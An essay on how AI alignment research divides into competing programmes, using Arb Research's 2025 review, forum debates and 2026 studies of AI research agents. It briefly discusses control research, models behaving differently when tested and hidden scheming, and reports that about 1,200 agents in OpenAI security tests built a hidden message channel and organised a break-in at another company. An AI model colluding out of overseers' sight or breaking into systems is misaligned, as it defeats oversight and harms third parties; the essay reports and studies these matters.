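Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a method must work the first time anyone tries it on a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will pass through many levels of power before that. They compare these intermediate systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. Collier similarly expects people to have more than one attempt if AI improves continuously, even if it improves quite fast.

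The essay *Contra Collier on IABIED* accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but says this is not enough. Even if progress is smooth, there will still be a first system that could take over, and failure with that one would be permanent. The essay also suggests that a weaker system might refrain from scheming only because it would gain nothing by it. Developers could then correct many other faults without ever discovering that the system would scheme if it stood to gain.

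Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) compares this danger to the limits of Newton's physics. Newton's laws passed an enormous number of tests, and the few signs of error were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But an engineer who used them to accelerate a spacecraft to 90 per cent of the speed of light would supply less than a third of the energy it needed. After repeated success, people can become confident in a shared assumption without having tested it in the conditions where it fails.

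Measurements can also show signs of danger that nobody knows how to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement describes the *Titan* submersible, whose owner, OceanGate, fitted sensors to monitor its experimental hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed all five people aboard. But outside experts had already warned that the vessel was dangerous, so the disaster was partly a failure to listen and does not show that nobody could have understood the data.

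Both sides can point to cases where trial and error worked or failed. They disagree about whether the faults developers can see in current systems have the same cause as the faults that would be fatal. If the cause is the same, each repair tests the assumption that the programmes share. If it is different, AI companies could improve their products for years and learn little about that assumption.

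### What people propose to do about it

Given the arithmetic, funders could deliberately support programmes that rely on different assumptions. They would have to know what each programme assumes, and some plans are too vague for anyone to tell. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the main account of Yann LeCun's idea for submissive AI is a presentation with few specifics. Funders would also have to pay for work that their usual advisers consider unlikely to succeed. The essay *Science advances one funeral at a time* notes that scientists can judge quality fairly easily within a paradigm but find it very hard to compare paradigms.

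Outsiders might question assumptions that everyone in the field shares, or bring new ones that nobody in it would think of. AE Studio proposed to involve neuroscientists and invited anyone to submit a neglected idea, and it planned to give prizes to the most promising suggestions after expert review. If those experts come from the existing programmes, they may reject the ideas that break with what the programmes share. Newcomers also have to learn enough about the problem to be useful, and may pick up the field's assumptions as they do.

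Testing the shared assumption directly could help much more. In the original example, five groups that all depend on it have a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Suppose a quick test shows whether the assumption is true, and if it is false, the groups can switch to five independent approaches, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success then rises to 52 per cent. This requires a reliable test, enough time to change direction, and alternatives that don't share some other mistake.

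In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced much less lift than published formulas predicted, so they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements. They found that a figure that designers had used for more than a century was about 50 per cent too high. A reader of *AI as a science* cited the Wrights to argue that people learn to control a technology by improving it, since the brothers solved steering only once they had a capable glider. Their wind tunnel method worked because small wings behaved enough like full-sized ones. Alignment researchers dispute whether small AI systems behave enough like powerful ones for a similar method to work.

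Yudkowsky and Soares would rather halt work on more powerful systems worldwide until people understand them. Under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations see such policies as unworkable and economically ruinous. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that few people would own eight such chips, because they cost over $200,000 in total, and that existing AI tools could stay in use.

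Proponents of a halt assume that governments can enforce it and that the extra time would be useful. Researchers could use the time to think of new approaches, but the 20 per cent ceiling would not rise if they all worked on programmes with the same false assumption. Somebody must also decide when to lift the halt. Soares doubted in 2023 that officials could tell a real solution from a convincing false one, so he preferred to stop entirely and look for another route, such as copying human minds into computers.

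Soares said officials might succeed if several teams had competing theories of how AI systems work and had shown their understanding by predicting strange faults before anyone observed them. This resembles Lakatos's test of a progressive programme, which an official could apply from outside the field. Even then, Soares expected the winning theory to face conditions that no laboratory had reproduced.

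## How alignment research is divided in 2025 and 2026

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers about 70 alignment programmes and estimates how many people work full-time on most of them. The reviewers gathered more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, mainly from the year to November 2025, and kept about 800. They spent only about two hours on each programme and were not specialists in most of them, though they asked 50 researchers to check the draft. The entry on AE Studio's work gave three papers invented titles, which the reviewers corrected after a reader from the company found them.

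### Large programmes and very small ones

The programmes differ enormously in size.

| Programme | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train models towards better behaviour and correct the faults that appear | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which algorithms a neural network has learned | 100–200 |
| Red-teaming | Attack current models to find their weaknesses | More than 100 |
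| Control | Get useful work from systems that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 |
| Heuristic explanations | Develop formal explanations that predict a network's rare, extreme behaviour | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds and machines form concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what aligns them | 3 |

The programmes in the last three rows, those of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, Wentworth and Kosoy, closely fit Soares's 2023 description. None has attracted more than about ten people. The eight theoretical programmes with estimates from Arb Research have between 14 and 73 people in total, some of whom may be counted twice. But interpretability, which Soares's critics cited as an area where people do build on one another's work, has kept growing. His observation still holds for the kind of research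 he knew best, but not for much of the rest.

The figure of 70 depends on how finely one divides the field. Arb Research grouped work that had similar methods or aims, or the same leaders and collaborators. Several entries cover different techniques for studying the inside of a network, and the people who use them often agree on why to do so. The number of camps that disagree about foundations would be much smaller.

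### What changed after 2023

Gavin, who helped write the 2023 edition of the review, was warned on entering the field that it was pre-paradigmatic, and came to agree because the active programmes had "changed completely" in five years. The field also had "nearly no ratchet". Researchers did not know what everyone else was doing, or what others had abandoned and why.

The next two years brought less turnover. Reverse engineering, control, red-teaming and several smaller programmes appear in both editions, mostly with more people in the later one. Gavin estimated that about 80 people worked on ambitious interpretability and about 10 on control at Redwood Research. The estimate for training models towards better behaviour fell from about 1,000 to "more than 500", probably because the estimates are rough rather than because people lost their jobs. The number of links in the review rose from about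 200 to 800, but Arb Research thinks the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, or 44 per cent over two years, so most of the extra links must come from a more thorough search or from people publishing more.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which they called emergent misalignment. This surprising result started a new research programme. Within the year, researchers at several organisations, including OpenAI, had published follow-up work, and Arb Research estimates that between 10 and 50 people now study the effect. Critics suggest that it partly reflects how sensitive models are to the wording of a prompt. This is a small example of researchers at different organisations pursuing the same result without first agreeing on foundations, although none of them had to give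 up a rival theory to do so.

### Who works on superintelligence

The forum post *PSA* argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It defines direct work as making sure that superintelligent systems share human values or follow human instructions. It counts the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably a new organisation called Sequent as doing this work. It classes most other safety research as indirect, including control, policy and tests of what models can do. The post does not say that this division of effort is a mistake, and its two writers later softened the title.

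One commenter considers the Alignment Research Center's work some of the most promising, but still counted "a few hundred" people doing direct alignment work, including those who study how honesty carries over to new situations or how to supervise systems on tasks that people find hard to check. Another asked why the list included the Center's speculative approach to interpretability but left out everyone who studies current models. A third objected to including debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, because it will not work at every level of capability either and only produces a training signal.

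Some of this disagreement arises because people have different levels of superintelligence in mind. A method might work on the first systems that surpass humans, and those systems might then help align their successors. Finding such a method is easier than finding one that works at any level of capability, and many more people are working on it.

The commenters also argued about whether engineers usually understand a thing before they build it. Canning came about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics. One commenter replied that understanding mainly helps people succeed on the first attempt, since someone who knows about germs will think of boiling the can. Another thought that theory without experiments had a poor record, but preferred it to experiments on a system that could kill everyone. Any count of the people working on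 superintelligence therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, and the camps already disagreed about that in 2022.

### Signs of shared standards

Several organisations now use common tests. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in a pilot, and Anthropic released an auditing tool, Petri, for anyone to use. Arb Research lists public benchmarks for interpretability methods and lie detectors.

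Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can hope to interpret, had become one of the most popular tools in the field. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported negative results when it tried them on practical tasks, so it gave research on them a lower priority. Many others kept working on them, and Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts on the approach from that year, some of them defending it. The two sides still disagree about the tool's future, but they can argue about the same results.

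Researchers agree less about tests for deception. Language models often recognise that someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Some critics argue instead that the scenarios are contrived and that researchers mistake role-play for scheming. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research runs such tests, reported in 2025 that its tests for the component skills of scheming were of limited use in predicting the results of its fuller tests.

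The programmes also concentrate on some problems more than others. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, matches them to a list of core problems one researcher drew up in 2023. It assigns 24 programmes to the problem that human values are hard to specify and 6 to the problem that capable systems may resist correction. These assignments are the reviewers' guesses about what each programme would achieve if it succeeded. Other camps would also write a different list of problems.

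Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for shared habits of checking. In a pilot, Navaie alone classified ten papers on training from human feedback, red-teaming, interpretability and robustness. In the full study, two people will classify each of at least 30 papers.

| What the paper contains | Share of ten papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A substantive discussion of its limitations | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
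| Results for the worst case or under attack | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
| A citation to independent verification of its central claim | 0% | 0–27.8% |

Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. The pilot is too small to establish much more than that, and its test is hard to pass because a paper announcing a new result can rarely cite a replication that nobody has had time to attempt. Most new chemistry papers might fail too, and the pilot has no comparison group. A better measure would be how many important claims have been independently checked two or three years later. Still, Danchev and colleagues found that biological claims were more reliable when unconnected teams had supported them, so the question deserves a larger study. The four papers that reported worst-case results were all about red-teaming or robustness, where the purpose is to find the worst case.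 Researchers in the other areas did not seem to make a habit of reporting it.

Governments have tried to encourage agreement on priorities. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) followed an international meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 to attract more public and private investment in safety research. People can agree that a problem deserves money without agreeing on how to solve it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in that area, and attributes this to how fast the technology is changing.

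In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report no consensus on which topics belong to AI safety, and argue that work on bias and privacy should count. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, rather than across the two. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both sides, so the divide may be less sharp than that figure suggests. The study did not measure the narrower divisions within alignment research.

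### Persuasion, or money and access

Much of the field's work now takes place at a few companies. AI companies pay for most of the largest programme, iterative alignment, although safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of the five large AI companies that Arb Research compares. This concentration could mean that the companies' approach has persuaded people, or that researchers went where they could find salaries and powerful models.

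Researchers had good reasons to change their minds. According to one commenter on *PSA*, many people had expected general AI to require a deep theory of intelligence, which might also have shown how to steer it. Companies instead built very capable language models with more data and computing power, and abstract theory became harder to connect to the systems that people had to align. Another commenter replied that many theorists had long thought language models might lead to general AI, and that the Alignment Research Center's methods apply to these models. That commenter also thought it natural for practical work to look more attractive as AI improves, because the problems that worry people are getting closer.

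Some theorists have converged without any company's encouragement. Abram Demski, in a passage reprinted by Arb Research, recalls that over a decade, research partners gradually drifted apart because of deep differences of taste. Then, within a few months, he and several colleagues seemed to have reached "a shared space". This is one person's impression of a small circle, but neither money nor access to models explains the change.

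Experiments, however, depend heavily on access to models. Few outsiders can study the most capable ones in detail, and even fewer can train one. One commenter on *PSA* thought outside organisations had lost influence as the companies grew and shared less. A researcher might therefore join a company's programme without thinking it the best one. AE Studio's survey of May 2024 fits this possibility. Few of the alignment researchers who answered thought the field was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived, so most were pursuing approaches they had not accepted.

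Outside funders provide a partial check. The Arb Research review lists Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as a funder of at least 25 programmes, from tests of dangerous capabilities to Kosoy's mathematics. In 2025 the foundation offered $40 million for work in 21 areas. Its choices suggest that it is deliberately hedging, and its money lets some researchers stay outside the companies. But a field that relies on one foundation for much of its variety could lose that variety if the foundation changed its priorities.

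Money and access explain well why so much research moved into companies, but they explain less well why interest in language models grew among people who did not need a company's permission. Choices inside the companies are hard to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that its researchers decide what to work on, but OpenAI decides whom to hire. As another commenter on *PSA* noted, company researchers probably have relevant private information, but they also have incentives that outsiders lack.

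### AI agents as researchers

AI agents could make it much easier to pursue many programmes at once. They can already search the literature, write code, run experiments and report the results, but people still choose what to study. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment in which METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models choose experiments once somebody has set the problem. They gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The human standard for each problem was the best attempt by any expert who tried it, and 24 experts took part in all. A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing counted as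 twice as efficient. A more efficient model could test more ideas with the same computing, which would make it easier to keep several programmes going. But Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as including the choice of interesting problems, which they did not test. Every problem also came with a score, which researchers without shared standards do not have.

The agents in *rTaste* had more freedom. Each read a recent paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. On average, a team of agents proposed no better experiments than a single agent using the same model. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals. This matters for parallel work because someone has to decide which of many easily generated proposals deserve an expensive test.

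In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe their company's attempt to run about 10,000 research agents as a scientific community. A few hundred lead investigators compete for computing time by writing proposals, which a panel of AI judges scores. Some investigators prefer unusual ideas, some extend existing results and others try to refute them. The investigators meet at conferences only periodically, so that different approaches can develop before everyone sees which is ahead. One person sets the broad questions and the budget but assigns no tasks.

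The agents were asked to improve the training of language models, and they soon converged on the idea of starting from a smaller model that had already had some training. One laboratory reported that this reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing. Other laboratories tested the underlying claim independently and did not all agree. Part of the earlier difficulty had been whether to count the computing used to train the small model, since similar results led to opposite conclusions depending on that choice. So even on a measurable problem, the agents needed to agree on how to interpret the measurements. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a simpler one that uses the same amount of computing, so the benefit of its organisation is unknown.

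Running many agents does not guarantee many distinct ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only about 5 per cent of 4,000 ideas from language models were not duplicates. Putting agents in separate groups does not guarantee that they work independently either. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests found a hidden channel in shared software storage, turned it into a message board and organised a break-in at another company. In a much smaller incident, an agent run by Asaria and colleagues found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results. A reader who counted the two laboratories as separate evidence would have thought the result better supported than it was.

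Agents may also change the balance between programmes. They help most where a computer can score the outcome, for example by testing whether an attack works or checking a proof. If a field had ten programmes with equal output, and agents made seven of them five times as productive but did not help the other three, those three would fall from 30 per cent of the field's output to about 8 per cent, even though nobody had found anything wrong with them. Across science, Hao and colleagues found a similar shift towards topics with plenty of data.

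### What a deadline changes

The leaders of large AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for fully automating AI research. *AI in 2025*, an essay that accompanies the Arb Research review, gives 2 to 20 years as the range of well-known commentators' forecasts for general AI. Alignment researchers may not have the time that continental drift took to win over most geologists, which was about half a century.

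The time it takes to persuade people matters much more when there is a deadline. A success is useful only if other camps accept it and companies adopt it before the deadline. The table gives the chance of this, assuming that each programme has the same chance of success every year and that a single programme would take 30 years on average.

| Time left | Five programmes, three years to win acceptance | Five programmes, one year to win acceptance | Ten programmes, three years to win acceptance |
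|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 28% | 49% | 49% |
| 10 years | 69% | 78% | 90% |
| 20 years | 94% | 96% | Over 99% |

With five years left, winning acceptance two years sooner helps as much as doubling the number of programmes, but with twenty years left it hardly matters. These figures also rest on assumptions that favour parallel work. If every programme needs 15 years of study that nobody can shorten, as in one version of Soares's model, the figures in the first two rows fall to zero. Three years may also be too short a time to allow for acceptance, since doctors took about ten to accept that bacteria cause most ulcers. Camps could save some of this time, without merging their programmes, by agreeing in advance on what would count as a success.

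When people expect dangerous systems to arrive also affects which programmes they join. Someone who expects them in 2028 has good reason to work on monitoring current models, while someone who expects them in 2045 has time to develop a theory. Disagreement about dates therefore keeps some variety in the field. If most researchers came to expect a short deadline, they might abandon the slow programmes together. The commenter on *PSA* who counted a few hundred alignment researchers worries about this. That commenter values practical work but thinks many people underrate foundational research, because practical methods could fail if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

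At the deadline, companies will have to choose a method whether or not the camps have agreed on one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce highly reliable arguments for the safety of their systems if powerful AI arrives soon. In that case, a company would release a powerful system with whatever safeguards it had ready, even if researchers were still waiting for one programme to persuade the others.
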